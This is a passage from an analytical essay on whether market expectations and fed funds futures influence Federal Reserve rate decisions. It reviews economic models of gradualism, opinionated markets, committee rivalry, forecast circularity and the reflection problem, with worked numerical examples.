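Faust writes that markets regularly met the Fed's announcements with "great surprise" during the recovery from the financial crisis, despite the Fed's new ways of communicating. Some of those surprises may have come from confusing guidance rather than a willingness to shock, but they are still evidence against a simple rule that the Fed does whatever traders have priced in.

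Second-hand accounts deserve less weight than a voting member's own words. In January 2022, Axios' *Why the Fed might want to jolt the markets* reported that the Fed likes to move gradually to avoid "spooking" markets. Futures implied only a 5 percent chance of a rate rise that week, and the committee left rates alone. But the description is the journalist's, and the article also quotes Mark Sobel, an outside commentator who thought "a measured jolt" might do some good. The article is evidence that the downside of surprising markets was under public discussion, but not that any voting member held back because of it.

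Public pushback is also easy to misread. After the October 2025 cut, then-chair Jerome Powell said that another cut in December was far from assured, as FXStreet's *FOMC* (2025) reported. He evidently knew what investors expected and did not want to be bound by it. Yet investors still expected a cut when the committee met in December, and the committee cut rates.

Later minutes contain a more direct example of officials citing market expectations as a reason for a vote, though the vote was to hold rates rather than change them. According to NDTV Profit's *Fed Minutes Show Almost All Officials Expect More Rate Hikes*, some officials who voted to hold in October 2026 noted that holding had become less risky because markets expected rate rises later.

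### A checklist and its limits

1. Identify the forecast and its date. The committee may have heard a price from that week and a survey from ten days earlier.
2. Trace how it reached the voters. A forecast that no briefing mentions can still matter if traders act on it and move a price that the committee does see.
3. Look up the interest-rate assumption behind the central bank's latest projection, and whether inflation reaches the target under it.
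4. Search the minutes, speeches and any transcripts for people who give expectations as a reason, and count how many of them had a vote.
5. Look for meetings at which the committee heard a clear expectation and did something else.

Positive answers to the first three items are very weak evidence that forecasts influence the committee's decisions. Even a committee that decides purely on the economy needs to know what markets expect, because the effect of its announcement depends on those expectations. Most large central banks will therefore turn out to watch market forecasts, whether or not they ever change a vote. Finding no route by which forecasts reach the committee is more informative, because it rules out influence.

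Members' stated reasons are also imperfect evidence of whether market prices affected their decisions. A member who cites market prices might have made the same decision for other reasons, as in Waller's case. A member who was swayed by prices may talk about inflation instead, since few central bankers want to admit that traders influenced the rate.

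## How an expectation can move a rate decision

Economists have modelled three reasons a central bank might let traders' expectations influence its decisions. It may dislike jumps in bond prices, it may have to allow for investors who think it is about to make a mistake, and its members may use market expectations to win arguments with one another. Each model has assumptions that a reader can check and predictions that could prove false.

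### A central bank that dislikes jumps in long-term rates

Stein and Sunderam (2018), in *The Fed, the Bond Market, and Gradualism in Monetary Policy*, assume that the Fed knows something about its intentions that markets don't, and that it dislikes sudden moves in long-term interest rates. Even a committee that cared only about jobs and inflation might want to avoid such moves, because they could damage heavily indebted financial firms, which would then lend less.

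Both assumptions have some support. Traders react to the Fed's announcements, which they would not do if it mechanically followed a rule based on public figures. Evidence for the dislike of jumps includes Alan Greenspan's remarks to the committee in March 1994. He said rates would eventually have to reach 4 to 4.5 percent, but he preferred a quarter-point step because he thought a half-point one would "create far more instability than we realize". Stein and Sunderam also counted terms such as "bond market" and "volatility" in 216 FOMC transcripts from 1985 to 2011 and found that their trend frequency rose about fourfold. They call this a crude exercise, and a committee can talk more about markets without voting differently.

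In a one-period version of the model, suppose the Fed learns privately that its policy rate should be permanently higher by *x*. It raises the rate by *kx*, where *k* is the fraction of the full change it chooses to make. Investors see the rise but not *x*. If they believe the Fed always makes a fraction *m* of the full change, they infer that the full change is *kx*/*m*. They expect the policy rate to rise by that much eventually, so long-term rates jump by *kx*/*m* at once.

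The Fed dislikes both falling short of its target and causing the jump, so it tries to minimise

(1 − *k*)²*x*² + θ(*kx*/*m*)²,

where θ is the weight it puts on the jump. It takes *m* as given, since today's decision can't change what investors already believe about its habits. Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero gives

*k* = *m*² / (*m*² + θ).

Investors who have watched the Fed for long enough will know its habits, so in equilibrium *m* equals *k*. Leaving aside the case in which the Fed never moves at all, the condition becomes

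*k*² + θ = *k*.

With θ = 0.2, the larger solution is about 0.72. A Fed that wants to raise its rate by 100 basis points therefore raises it by 72. Investors know the Fed makes only 72 percent of the change it wants, so they infer the full 100, and long-term rates still jump by 100. The Fed ends up 28 basis points short of its target without having reduced the jump. Stein and Sunderam derive the same condition for the simplest case of their model.

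The Fed would do better if it could commit to moving all the way. Long-term rates would jump by the same 100 basis points, the shortfall would disappear, and the loss would fall from about 0.28*x*² to 0.20*x*². But once investors believed the promise, the Fed could raise its rate by only 83 basis points and they would take that for the whole change, reducing the loss to about 0.17*x*². Investors would learn to expect this and would read a rise of 83 as a sign of 100, which would tempt the Fed to raise its rate by even less, 78 basis points. This would continue until the rise shrank to 72, where the Fed would no longer gain by moving less.

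Nobody can enforce a promise about information that only the Fed has. Stein and Sunderam therefore suggest appointing central bankers who care less about market jumps than society does, or encouraging that attitude within the institution. *Gradualism in Monetary Policy* (Stein and Sunderam, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that forward guidance can't solve the problem. By announcing a path for rates in advance, the Fed can commit itself to responding more slowly to what it later learns, but not more quickly.

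In the full model, the Fed's choices contain random variation, for instance because it rounds to quarter points, so investors can no longer work out its target exactly. If the variance of this noise is a tenth of the variance of changes in the target, a Fed with θ = 0.2 moves 81 percent of the way to its target. With much less noise, the model has two stable outcomes, in which the Fed moves either 73 percent of the way or only 8 percent. In the slow outcome, investors expect tiny steps, so they treat any rise as the start of a long series. A larger move would therefore push long-term rates up sharply, so the Fed barely moves, as investors expected. The economy and the Fed's preferences are the same in both outcomes, and only investors' beliefs about the Fed differ.

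The model also predicts that the Fed will respond slowly to public news. After a bad inflation report, the Fed is tempted to raise its rate by less than the report warrants, to suggest that its private view has softened. It does so even if very little of its information is private.

### How the pull depends on the published probability

Forecasting questions are often about yes-or-no decisions, and Stein and Sunderam sketch such a case. The Fed must decide whether to start reducing its bond purchases. Investors have come to believe, more or less arbitrarily, that it will do so only if the next jobs report shows more than 200,000 new jobs. The report shows 160,000. The Fed may consider the difference meaningless, but investors now think a reduction is unlikely. If the Fed goes ahead, they will conclude that it wants much higher rates than they had thought, and bond yields will jump. If the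 Fed dislikes such jumps, it may wait.

A numerical example shows how strong this pull is at different published probabilities. Suppose the Fed's private information could justify changing its long-run rate by anything from −50 to +50 basis points, with every value equally likely. Investors believe it will raise its policy rate now if the justified change is above a cut-off. If they put the chance of a rise at *p*, they infer from a rise that the justified change is in the top fraction *p* of the range, and long-term rates go up by 50(1 − *p*) basis points. If the Fed holds, long-term rates fall by 50*p* basis points.

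| Published chance of a rise | Increase in long-term rates if the Fed raises (basis points) | Fall in long-term rates if it holds (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 42.5 | 7.5 |
| 35% | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 85% | 7.5 | 42.5 |
| 98% | 1 | 49 |

When investors see a 50 percent chance of a rate rise, either decision moves long-term rates by the same amount, so a dislike of jumps gives the Fed no reason to prefer one. At 85 percent, holding would move them nearly six times as much as raising. The dislike of jumps always pushes the Fed towards the outcome that investors consider more likely, and the push strengthens as they become more certain. For their own yes-or-no case, Stein and Sunderam claim only that a change in the cut-off investors expect shifts the Fed's actual cut-off in the same direction. A strong enough economic case for the less expected decision would still outweigh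 the Fed's dislike of the jump.

The committee in the model dislikes jumps in either direction, whereas Waller worried only that inaction would lower market rates. That is a concern for someone who wants borrowing to stay expensive, but a colleague who wanted cheaper borrowing might have welcomed the fall.

Investors learn little from a move they regard as routine. After the Fed reduced its monthly bond purchases in December 2013, it cut them by another $10 billion at each of the following meetings. Markets soon expected the pattern to continue, although every statement said that purchases were "not on a preset course". The Fed could then keep cutting with little market reaction, but stopping would have surprised investors. A forecaster should therefore consider a settled pattern somewhat more likely to continue than the economic data alone suggest.

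Stein and Sunderam propose an empirical test of the model. A Fed that dislikes jumps should also cut its rate when the term premium on long-term bonds rises, to steady long-term rates. With θ = 0.2, the cut would be about 28 percent of the increase in the premium. Other researchers have found that the Fed has moved more gradually since about 2000. If a growing dislike of jumps explains this, the Fed should also have become more responsive to the term premium, and if it hasn't, the explanation is wrong. Gradual moves alone are weak evidence of such a dislike, because a central bank that is unsure how strongly the economy will respond also has reason to take small steps. Stein and Sunderam accept that this uncertainty probably explains part of the Fed's caution.

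### Investors who think the Fed is wrong

Market expectations can also affect a central bank that doesn't mind volatility. In the model in *Monetary Policy with Opinionated Markets* (Caballero and Simsek, 2022), the Fed only wants to keep output at its sustainable level. Investors have their own opinion about future demand and don't defer to the Fed's. If the Fed is more optimistic than they are, they regard a rate rise as a mistake and expect further mistakes. They therefore expect a weaker economy and spend less now, so the Fed needs a smaller rise.

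The output gap is the difference between actual and sustainable output. In the simplest version of the model, in which prices don't change, the Fed aims for a gap of zero by setting

policy rate = normal rate + extra demand the Fed expects + output gap investors expect next period.

Suppose the normal rate is 3 percent and the Fed expects extra demand to raise the appropriate rate by 1 percentage point. If investors agreed, the Fed would set a rate of 4 percent. But investors expect no extra demand, and they think 60 percent of the disagreement will remain next period, so they expect the Fed's rate to be too high then and to push output 0.6 points below its sustainable level. The Fed therefore sets 3 + 1 − 0.6 = 3.4 percent, a weighted average of the 4 percent implied by the Fed's view and the 3 percent implied by the investors' view.

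Now suppose that the Fed expects no extra demand but investors do. They think the Fed's rate will be too low next period, so they expect a boom and spend more today. The Fed raises its rate to 3.6 percent although its own opinion of the economy has not changed, which makes this a case of influence. It expects to reverse the rise later, as investors learn from new data that they were too optimistic.

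This compromise is the best the Fed can do, given how investors behave. A Fed that dislikes jumps would gain from a reputation for ignoring the bond market, but in this model the Fed would miss its own goal if it ignored what investors think. The model doesn't require private information, since the Fed and investors can fully know each other's opinions and still disagree. The compromise depends on investors' view of the economy, and a market price for the next rate decision is only a rough guide to that view.

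To support their assumptions, Caballero and Simsek compared forecasts by Fed staff with the Blue Chip survey from 1990 to 2013. When the staff expected higher inflation than private forecasters did, they also tended to expect a higher policy rate, and these disagreements often lasted for many quarters. The pattern did not hold in 2012 and 2013, when the policy rate was near zero and the argument was about bond purchases. The comparison is good evidence that the Fed and private forecasters disagree about the economy for long periods, but it doesn't show that the Fed adjusts its rate in response to those disagreements.

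In the model, the central bank only partly accommodates market expectations, so it can still disappoint investors. In December 2007, the Fed cut its rate by a quarter point when markets had expected more. Share prices fell, and a Morgan Stanley economist told the *Wall Street Journal*, "There's a growing sense the Fed doesn't get it." Counting only the meetings at which the Fed delivered exactly what markets expected would miss any such partial influence.

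The Fed also has reason to raise rates by less if it can't tell how investors will interpret the rise. Investors may take it as a sign that the Fed expects strong demand for years when it expects only a few strong months. Long-term rates then go up more than the Fed wanted, which Caballero and Simsek call a tantrum. Explaining the Fed's view helps even if it convinces nobody, because investors then know what the Fed believes.

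The model would be wrong if investors simply adopted the Fed's view after each announcement, since they would no longer disagree with it. It would also be wrong if investors' opinions had no effect on spending until the Fed acted, which is probably the more serious doubt. In the model, a single household does all the investing and spending, but the people who actually trade bonds account for a small part of spending. Their opinions can affect everyone else's spending only through mortgage rates, share prices and other market prices.

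### From market prices to spending

*FCI-plot* (Caballero and Simsek, 2026), first prepared for a 2025 Federal Reserve conference, addresses this link with a model in which the Fed affects spending through financial conditions, a weighted average of long-term interest rates, share and house prices, and exchange rates. Some of the movement in these conditions is noise, caused by money flowing in and out of markets for reasons unrelated to the economy.

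In earlier research with colleagues, Caballero and Simsek found that a random flow of money into the stock market raises share prices, and later output and inflationary pressure. The Fed then raises its policy rate, after a substantial delay. A market move that contained no economic news can therefore change policy, even if no committee member wants to please investors. Because of the delay, this route matters more for questions about next year's rates than for questions about the next meeting.

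Professional traders could bet against the noise, but they hold back when they are unsure what the Fed is trying to achieve. The paper proposes that the Fed publish the path it expects financial conditions to take. Betting against the noise would then be less risky for traders, even if they disagreed with the Fed about the economy.

The August revision of *Forward Guidance and Financial Conditions* (Caballero and Simsek, 2026) adds that guidance has a drawback. It moves asset prices today, when the economy may not need them to move, and a Fed that changes its rate slowly can't fully offset this. More guidance is therefore not always better, and it is most valuable when markets are noisy and policy is hard to predict. Guidance about interest rates is also less informative than guidance about financial conditions. If the Fed projects a lower rate, traders can't easily tell whether it expects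 weak demand or expects nervous investors to require a higher return on risky assets. Guidance about financial conditions is still theoretical, since central banks in practice give guidance about interest rates.

### Rivalry inside the committee

The models discussed so far treat the Fed as a single decision-maker. In *Central Banking with Many Voices*, Vissing-Jorgensen (2020) starts instead from disagreement among its policymakers. She argues that they compete to move market expectations, through speeches and sometimes leaks, because colleagues are reluctant to contradict what the Fed has led markets to expect. A member who shifts those expectations before a meeting therefore enters it with an advantage.

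Committee transcripts support this argument better than public speeches could. In June 2012 Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas Fed, asked colleagues to "not use the argument that markets expect us to do X or Y", and wanted to know what was leading markets to expect it. His request suggests that someone had been using the argument, or that he expected someone to. In October 1989, after newspaper reports about policy, Greenspan told the committee that the articles had "very severely restricted our options, or it could". These remarks show that senior officials believed expectations could limit their choices, but they don't show that any vote changed.

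Vissing-Jorgensen builds a model with two members. Suppose one prefers a rate of 4.00 percent and the other 4.50. If neither says anything before the meeting, they settle on 4.25. If either has given markets information about the members' preferences, both want to avoid a rate that makes the Fed look as if it keeps changing its mind. The rate is then

*r* = (α × *A* + β × *M*) / (α + β),

where *A* is the average rate that the two members prefer, *M* is what the market believes that average to be, α is the weight on their own preferences and β is the weight on not contradicting the market's belief.

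If α and β are equal, and the member who wants 4.50 convinces the market that the average is 4.50 by talking selectively to reporters, the committee sets 4.375 percent. A real committee would round this, so the effect would be to tip a close decision in that member's favor. The other member has the same incentive to talk the market down. If both do it equally well, their efforts cancel out and the market again believes the average is 4.25.

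Neither member has gained, and both have lost some freedom to respond to news. Suppose new data then lift both preferred rates by a quarter point before the meeting. Their average is now 4.50, but the committee sets only 4.375 because of what the market expects. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each member does better by talking whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither had talked.

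The dilemma requires strong disagreement, little expected news before the meeting, and enough scope to mislead the market. In the example, the standard deviation of news-driven changes in each member's preferred rate must be below about 0.18 percentage points. If more news is expected, a second outcome is possible in which both members stay silent, and both prefer it. The competition should therefore be most intense when the committee is split and a meeting is near. One side may also win if it is better informed, gives its account first, or is more willing to break the rules.

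Faust saw this rivalry from inside the Fed. From 2010, the split between "hawks", who worry more about inflation, and "doves", who worry more about unemployment, became very public. Vissing-Jorgensen summarises his account as a tug-of-war over expectations that affect later policy. Faust adds that both sides also had an interest in keeping their deliberations private, so their speeches reveal little about the eventual compromise. A run of speeches may therefore move the market's forecast without making it more accurate.

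This is a documented case of people with an incentive to shape a forecast in order to shape its outcome. The source of the expectation also matters. In Stein and Sunderam's model, the central bank wants to avoid any surprise, even if the market's expectation came from an unfounded rumour, but Vissing-Jorgensen argues that expectations constrain the committee more when they rest on something the Fed has disclosed, because contradicting them makes it look inconsistent.

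She supports her argument that disclosure limits the Fed by comparing rate changes before and after February 1994, when it began announcing them. The Fed made 62 of its 93 changes between scheduled meetings from 1982 to 1993, but only 7 of 62 from 1994 to 2016. She suggests that it avoids changing rates between meetings because an announcement would limit its choices at the next one. The figures fit her argument, but the Fed may simply have found scheduled meetings the natural occasion to explain a decision.

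Her account would be hard to defend if members' speeches and hints did not move market prices, or if a change in members' preferences were enough for the committee to abandon a course it had led markets to expect.

### Predictable decisions without influence

A sceptic can accept that markets predict the Fed well and still deny that they influence it. Faust gives the example of a driver who slows down before every bump because the car has bad shock absorbers. Once the car has new ones and the driver knows they work, the driver no longer needs to slow down. In the same way, households and firms cut their spending less if they expect the Fed to support a weak economy. To expect this, they need to understand the Fed's reaction function, meaning how it responds to new information. That understanding also lets them forecast its decisions, and the forecasts will be accurate even if no committee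 member looks at them.

On this view, good guidance weakens one of the reasons to follow markets. Vissing-Jorgensen argues that if the public fully understood how the Fed thinks, expectations would adjust with every data release. The Fed could then change course without seeming erratic, so β would be close to zero. She doubts the public understands the Fed nearly that well, since it has to follow as many as nineteen policymakers. In a 2016 Brookings survey of Fed watchers and academics, only 34 percent said they had a very clear or mostly clear understanding of how the Fed responds to news.

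Accurate forecasts are no evidence of influence, since a well-understood reaction function could explain most of the agreement between prices and decisions just before a meeting. Predictable decisions don't rule out influence either. In the 2022 model of Caballero and Simsek, the Fed and investors agree on how the Fed will respond to their disagreement, so investors can predict a compromise that exists only because of their own views. A Fed that dislikes jumps also has a reason to lean towards the expected outcome as long as it keeps even a little information to itself, though the more it leans, the less it can learn from market prices.

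The explanations differ most clearly when the price of a rate contract moves for no economic reason. If a large trader pushed the market-implied chance of a rate rise from 50 to 70 percent and other investors believed the new figure, a Fed that responds only to the data would ignore the change. A Fed that dislikes jumps in market prices would become somewhat more likely to raise rates. A Fed facing opinionated investors would respond only if their view of the economy had also changed. If the committee feels bound mainly by expectations that its own members created, the trader's bet would affect the decision much less than a member's speech that moved the price by the same amount.

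## When following the forecast makes it less informative

A central bank that reacts to forecasts also changes them, because forecasters allow for its reaction. Suppose a bank aims for 2 percent inflation and always raises interest rates enough to bring down any higher forecast. Forecasters who see inflation building will still predict 2 percent, because they expect the bank to raise rates enough to stop it. The bank then sees the same forecast whether or not the economy needs higher rates.

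A forecast can become less informative when policymakers follow it, which economists call the circularity problem. They first worried about it with inflation forecasts, but a similar problem affects share prices, bond yields and sometimes forecasts of the rate decision itself.

### Steering by inflation forecasts

In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) asked whether a central bank could set policy by following private inflation forecasts, taken from surveys or asset prices. Their model has slow-moving prices and shocks to both supply and demand, but a much simpler example shows the main idea.

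Let *s* be how far inflation would end up above target, in percentage points, if the bank did nothing. Forecasters know *s* and the bank doesn't. The bank sees only the gap *g* between their forecast and 2 percent, and it tightens policy enough to lower inflation by *k* times that gap. Forecasters allow for this, so

*g* = *s* − *kg*, which gives *g* = *s* / (1 + *k*).

If *s* is 1, forecasters predict inflation of 2.5 percent when *k* is 1, 2.1 percent when *k* is 9, and 2.01 percent when *k* is 99. A stronger reaction keeps inflation closer to the target but leaves the bank a smaller signal to react to. With *k* at 99, a bank that misread the forecast by 0.01 points would tighten about as much as if inflation were heading for 3 percent.

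If the bank insists on a forecast of exactly 2 percent, it has to set a higher rate when *s* is 1 than when *s* is 0, but it can't tell the two cases apart because the forecast is the same in both. If it then sets the same rate in both cases, the forecasts will differ. Bernanke and Woodford show that strict targeting of private forecasts typically has no rational expectations equilibrium, meaning no outcome in which forecasters correctly anticipate policy while the bank sets policy from their forecasts. Policies close to strict targeting are likely to work badly too.

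Looser rules that respond to forecasts are particularly likely to allow several equilibria. For instance, firms that expect high inflation raise their prices, so if the central bank reacts too weakly, more than one inflation forecast could prove correct.

Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but a central bank must ultimately rely on its own structural model, a set of equations describing how interest rates affect spending and prices. A bank that could estimate *s* from its own data would tighten by the right amount, and forecasters would then predict 2 percent because the policy was right. Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, a blog post by a supporter of nominal GDP targeting, quotes them as calling it desirable to keep private forecasts at the target in this way. They also thought the bank could ask forecasters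 about the shocks hitting the economy and put the answers into its model. In the example, forecasters would report *s* itself, which the bank's reaction doesn't erase.

Woodford (2007), in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, describes how central banks in Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand use a version of this. They adjust interest rates until their own projections meet a stated criterion, and they publish the projections so outsiders can check. The Bank of England makes its own inflation projection even when it assumes the market's path for interest rates.

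Woolsey objects that Bernanke and Woodford assume forecasters know the true model, when nobody does. He would have the bank adjust somewhat to private forecasts even when it thinks they are wrong. That seems reasonable for a bank that doubts its own model.

### Asking the market for the setting instead

Bernanke and Woodford were partly answering the economists Kevin Dowd and Scott Sumner, who had proposed tying monetary policy to the price of a futures contract on inflation or nominal GDP (the economy's output at current prices). In 1995 Sumner suggested that the Fed use nominal GDP futures as a guide. If the Fed targets 5 percent growth and traders expect it to correct any deviation, the price stays near 5 percent and gives no early warning.

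In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2009), Sumner didn't dispute this criticism of his 1995 plan. He replied that Bernanke and Woodford had themselves suggested an alternative: using the market to identify the policy setting that would hit the target. He argued that his 1989 and 2006 plans did this, as did Dowd's 1994 plan.

Under Sumner's preferred plan, the Fed offers to buy or sell any number of nominal GDP futures at a price corresponding to 5 percent growth. A trader who expects 6 percent buys contracts. For each purchase, the Fed sells bonds on the open market, which takes money out of the economy and lowers expected growth. Traders stop buying once they no longer expect growth above 5 percent. The price contains no information because the Fed keeps it fixed.

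James Hamilton, another economist in the debate, objected that someone who expected 6 percent growth would want to buy an almost infinite number of contracts. Sumner answered in Cato Unbound's *Clearing up Some Miscommunication* (2009) that traders have to put down money for each contract, and that every purchase reduces the expected growth that made buying attractive.

Sumner had also proposed an auction in 1997. Traders state how many nominal GDP contracts they would buy or sell at each possible policy setting, and the Fed picks the setting at which buy and sell orders are closest to equal. In a hypothetical example, traders would buy 900 contracts and sell 300 if the Fed's rate were 3.75 percent, buy 600 and sell 550 at 4.00 percent, and buy 300 and sell 800 at 4.25 percent, so the Fed would choose 4.00 percent. Sumner still preferred his original plan, partly because the auction could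 fail in a deep slump if no interest rate of zero or more balanced the orders.

Under such an auction, a forecasting question about the Fed's rate would by design resolve to whatever rate the market chose. Traders would still have a reason to get the economics right, because their contracts pay according to nominal GDP and they would lose money if they steered the Fed to a rate that made nominal GDP miss its target. Fed funds futures, by contrast, pay according to the rate itself. If the Fed set whatever rate those futures implied, any rate traders agreed on would prove correct, and nobody would profit from working out which rate the economy needed.

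### One price with two meanings

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies an authority that uses market prices to decide when to help firms in trouble. The authority could be a bank supervisor, or a company board considering whether to replace a chief executive.

Suppose the authority wants to help any firm worth less than 50, and its help adds 10 to the firm's value. Traders know what each firm is worth. If they expect help for a firm worth 45, they will pay 55 for it. They will also pay 55 for a firm that is worth 55 and needs no help. The authority therefore can't tell from a price of 55 whether to act, and the same is true of every price from 50 up to 60.

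An authority that sees only the price has to treat both firms alike. If it helps whenever it sees a price of 55, the stronger firm becomes worth 65, and traders won't sell it for 55. If it never helps at that price, the weaker firm stays worth 45, and traders won't pay 55. So no set of prices is consistent with what the authority wants to do. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trading, in which dealers refuse to quote prices because they would lose money.

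The authority can solve the problem if it has reasonably good information of its own. For example, it might inspect each firm and estimate its value to within 4. If it estimates one firm's value at 48, the true value lies between 44 and 52, which leaves the authority unsure whether to help. But the price of 55 means that the firm is worth either 45 or 55, and the inspection rules out 55. The authority therefore learns that the firm is worth 45, which it could not have learned from the inspection or the price alone.

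This works as long as the largest possible error in the estimate is less than half of what the help adds, so less than 5 here. With errors of up to 6, an estimate of 50 could come from either firm. Near the limit, the authority may also end up helping too often or too rarely, depending on whether it watches share prices or debt prices. In general, market prices are most useful to an authority that already knows a good deal, so they complement inspection rather than replace it.

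The ambiguity arises because the action raises the price. If the authority instead closed weak firms at a loss of 10 to their owners, firms worth less than 50 would trade below 40 and the others at 50 or more, so the authority could tell from the price which ones to close. Some evidence suggests that real prices are also ambiguous when help is likely. Bond and colleagues cite research finding that the debt of weaker American banks rose in price after unexpectedly poor examination results, presumably because investors expected supervisors to force improvements.

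A rate cut in a weakening economy is also a corrective action, since it supports share prices. Steady share prices before a Fed meeting may mean that investors think the economy is healthy, or that they think it is weak and expect the Fed to cut rates. If the Fed took steady prices as a reason not to cut, prices could fall because investors had been counting on a cut.

Bond and colleagues show that a prediction market on the authority's decision would remove the ambiguity in their model, however poor the authority's own information. If a firm's price is 55 and help is almost certain, the firm is worth 45 without help; if there is no chance of help, it is worth the full 55. They note that fed funds futures already serve as such a market for monetary policy. The Fed can therefore use forecasts of its rate decision, even if it has no wish to follow them, to judge how much of a move in share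 prices or bond yields reflects its own expected actions. This is harder in practice than in the model, where traders know the true value and prices contain no risk premium.

Announcing a fixed rule, such as "help whenever the price is below 52", doesn't give the authority what it wants either. Bond and colleagues prove that an authority whose rule depends only on the price of one security makes the wrong choice over a range of values at least as wide as the boost, which is 10 here.

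### An experiment with student traders

Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013), in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, tested these predictions in a laboratory for a type of bond that converts into shares when a bank gets into trouble. Some economists want a fall in the bank's share price to trigger the conversion, because accounting figures tend to lag behind its true condition.

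The Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018) describes the sessions, which involved 424 undergraduate volunteers. In each round, ten traders had 110 seconds to trade an asset with an underlying value between $2 and $8. The asset was meant to convert if that value was below $5, and conversion raised the value by $2 in some sessions and lowered it by $2 in others. When conversion raised the value, an asset worth $3.50 could end up worth $5.50, the same as one that started at $5.50 and needed no conversion. In some sessions, conversion was automatic when the median price fell below $5. In others, three participants played regulators, who saw the price but not the value and earned money for correct decisions.

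Prices often strayed from the asset's final value, and the wrong assets frequently converted. Most of these problems occurred when the underlying value was close to $5. Both the automatic trigger and the regulators worked well at values further from $5, though regulators made errors over a wider range of values than the trigger did.

Davis and colleagues also ran sessions in which regulators and traders could see a prediction market on whether conversion would happen. Prices then tracked values more closely and errors occurred over a narrower range, but the total number of errors hardly fell. Regulators also made mistakes when conversion lowered the asset's value, although in theory they should be able to read the price correctly in that case.

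In a second experiment, with 234 volunteers, each regulator had a 50 percent chance of learning the true value. Traders didn't know whether the regulators had learned it, but tended to trade as if they always had. When conversion raised the asset's value, this led uninformed regulators to make so many errors that the automatic trigger did better overall. Private information therefore helped less than it did in the model.

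A few minutes of trading by students is only weak evidence about the Fed, whose staff have decades of data and whose decisions attract professional traders. But the experimenters set the true values, so they could count mistakes directly, which nobody can do for a real economy. Errors were concentrated near the trigger, which suggests that market prices are least reliable in close decisions, when a committee might most want to consult them.

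### When traders study the central bank instead of the economy

In the examples so far, traders know the state of the economy or the firm, and the only difficulty is inferring it from prices. In *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, Morris and Shin (2018) consider traders who each have a little information and must decide how much to rely on it. They call the result the "reflection problem", after Paul Samuelson's comparison of a central bank watching markets to a monkey reacting to its own reflection in a mirror.

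Each trader in their model has some private information about the economy and also hears a public story, the conventional wisdom of the moment. Both are right on average but contain errors. Traders make money by matching the central bank's decision. The bank wants to match the true state of the economy, and it sets

*r* = λ × *a* + (1 − λ) × *z*,

where *r* is its decision, *a* is the traders' average position, *z* is its own information, such as an unpublished survey, and λ is the weight it puts on the market.

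When the bank averages over many traders, errors in their private information cancel out, but errors in public information remain because all the traders share it. The bank therefore wants traders to rely on their private information. But if the bank follows the market, a trader who wants to predict the bank has to predict other traders, and public information is the best guide to what they think.

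In Morris and Shin's numerical example, traders care only about matching the bank, the public story is as precise as the bank's own information, and each trader's private information is twice as precise as either. The table follows from their formulas.

| Weight the bank puts on the market | Weight traders put on private information | Bank's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
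| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

A bank that ignores the market makes large errors because it has only its own survey. Doing whatever the market expects leads to equally large errors, because traders then stop using their private information and the market reflects only public information. The best weight to put on the market's expectation is 0.63. A bank that can't commit in advance chooses 0.71, because once traders have taken their positions it is tempted to rely on them a little more. Traders anticipate this and use less of their private information.

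These numbers depend on the assumed precisions, and the bank should put more weight on the market when traders know more. The result also assumes that the bank can't correct for the public story. If it could measure that story exactly and subtract its influence, it could recover almost all of the traders' private information. Morris and Shin don't consider this realistic, though a central bank that reads the same newspapers as traders could presumably make a partial correction.

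In this model too, clearer communication has a drawback: a more precise public story directly improves the market's average guess, but it also encourages traders to neglect what they know themselves. In an earlier paper, *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, Morris and Shin (2005) argued that when a central bank is good at influencing expectations, market prices may reflect its own assessment of the economy back to it.

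Traders may also stop acting on private information if the government's response would remove their profit. Someone who discovers that a firm is in trouble can normally make money by betting against it, but not if the bets lower the price and the government responds with a rescue. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) shows that a government that learns from prices can weaken traders' incentive to trade on information in this way. The published version, *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015), finds that a government should sometimes commit to relying less on prices.

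A policymaker can therefore still learn from markets if it has good information of its own, or if it limits how strongly it reacts to them. The FOMC has its own forecasts, so it seems to meet the first condition. How strongly it reacts to markets is much harder to observe.

### Recognising a circular forecast

Morris and Shin warn in the abstract of *Central bank forward guidance and the signal value of market prices* that traders may give "too much weight to central bankers' utterances" and too little to economic data. An analyst can check for this by comparing how far the market-implied probability of a rate rise moves in the hour after inflation or jobs figures come out with how far it moves after officials speak. Forecasts that follow the bank's words more closely than the data are a sign of circularity.

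Inflation swaps may be a real example. One side makes fixed payments and the other pays according to actual inflation, so the fixed rate is often used as a measure of expected inflation. Morris and Shin report that this rate began to move in lockstep with ordinary bond yields, especially after 2014. One possible reason is that traders knew central banks were watching the swap rate, so when it fell, they expected easier policy and bought bonds, which lowered yields. Strong investor demand for fixed payments could also have tied the two rates together, and Morris and Shin leave open how much that demand mattered.

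In October 2019, The Economist's *Can central bankers talk too much?* reported a similar charge by economists at Goldman Sachs, who accused the Fed of building a "hall of mirrors". They said it was signalling its plans to bond markets while taking its cues from them, so that both became more pessimistic and lost sight of the real economy. The economists were outside observers, and their accusation isn't evidence of why any committee member voted as they did.

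The check can also give misleading results. Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019), in *Can more public information raise uncertainty?*, compared forward guidance across countries and found that it generally made government bond yields respond less to economic news. But guidance tied to a date in the near future made yields respond more, even though it made market signals less informative in the model they use to explain this. A strong response to data therefore doesn't prove that traders are thinking independently. Speeches can also contain news about the economy, and officials often speak soon after important figures come out, so an analyst should exclude days that had both a speech and a major data release.

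A forecast that mainly reflects what officials say may be very accurate about the next decision, because officials know what they intend to do. But the committee can't treat it as independent evidence that the decision is right.

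## Telling influence from good anticipation

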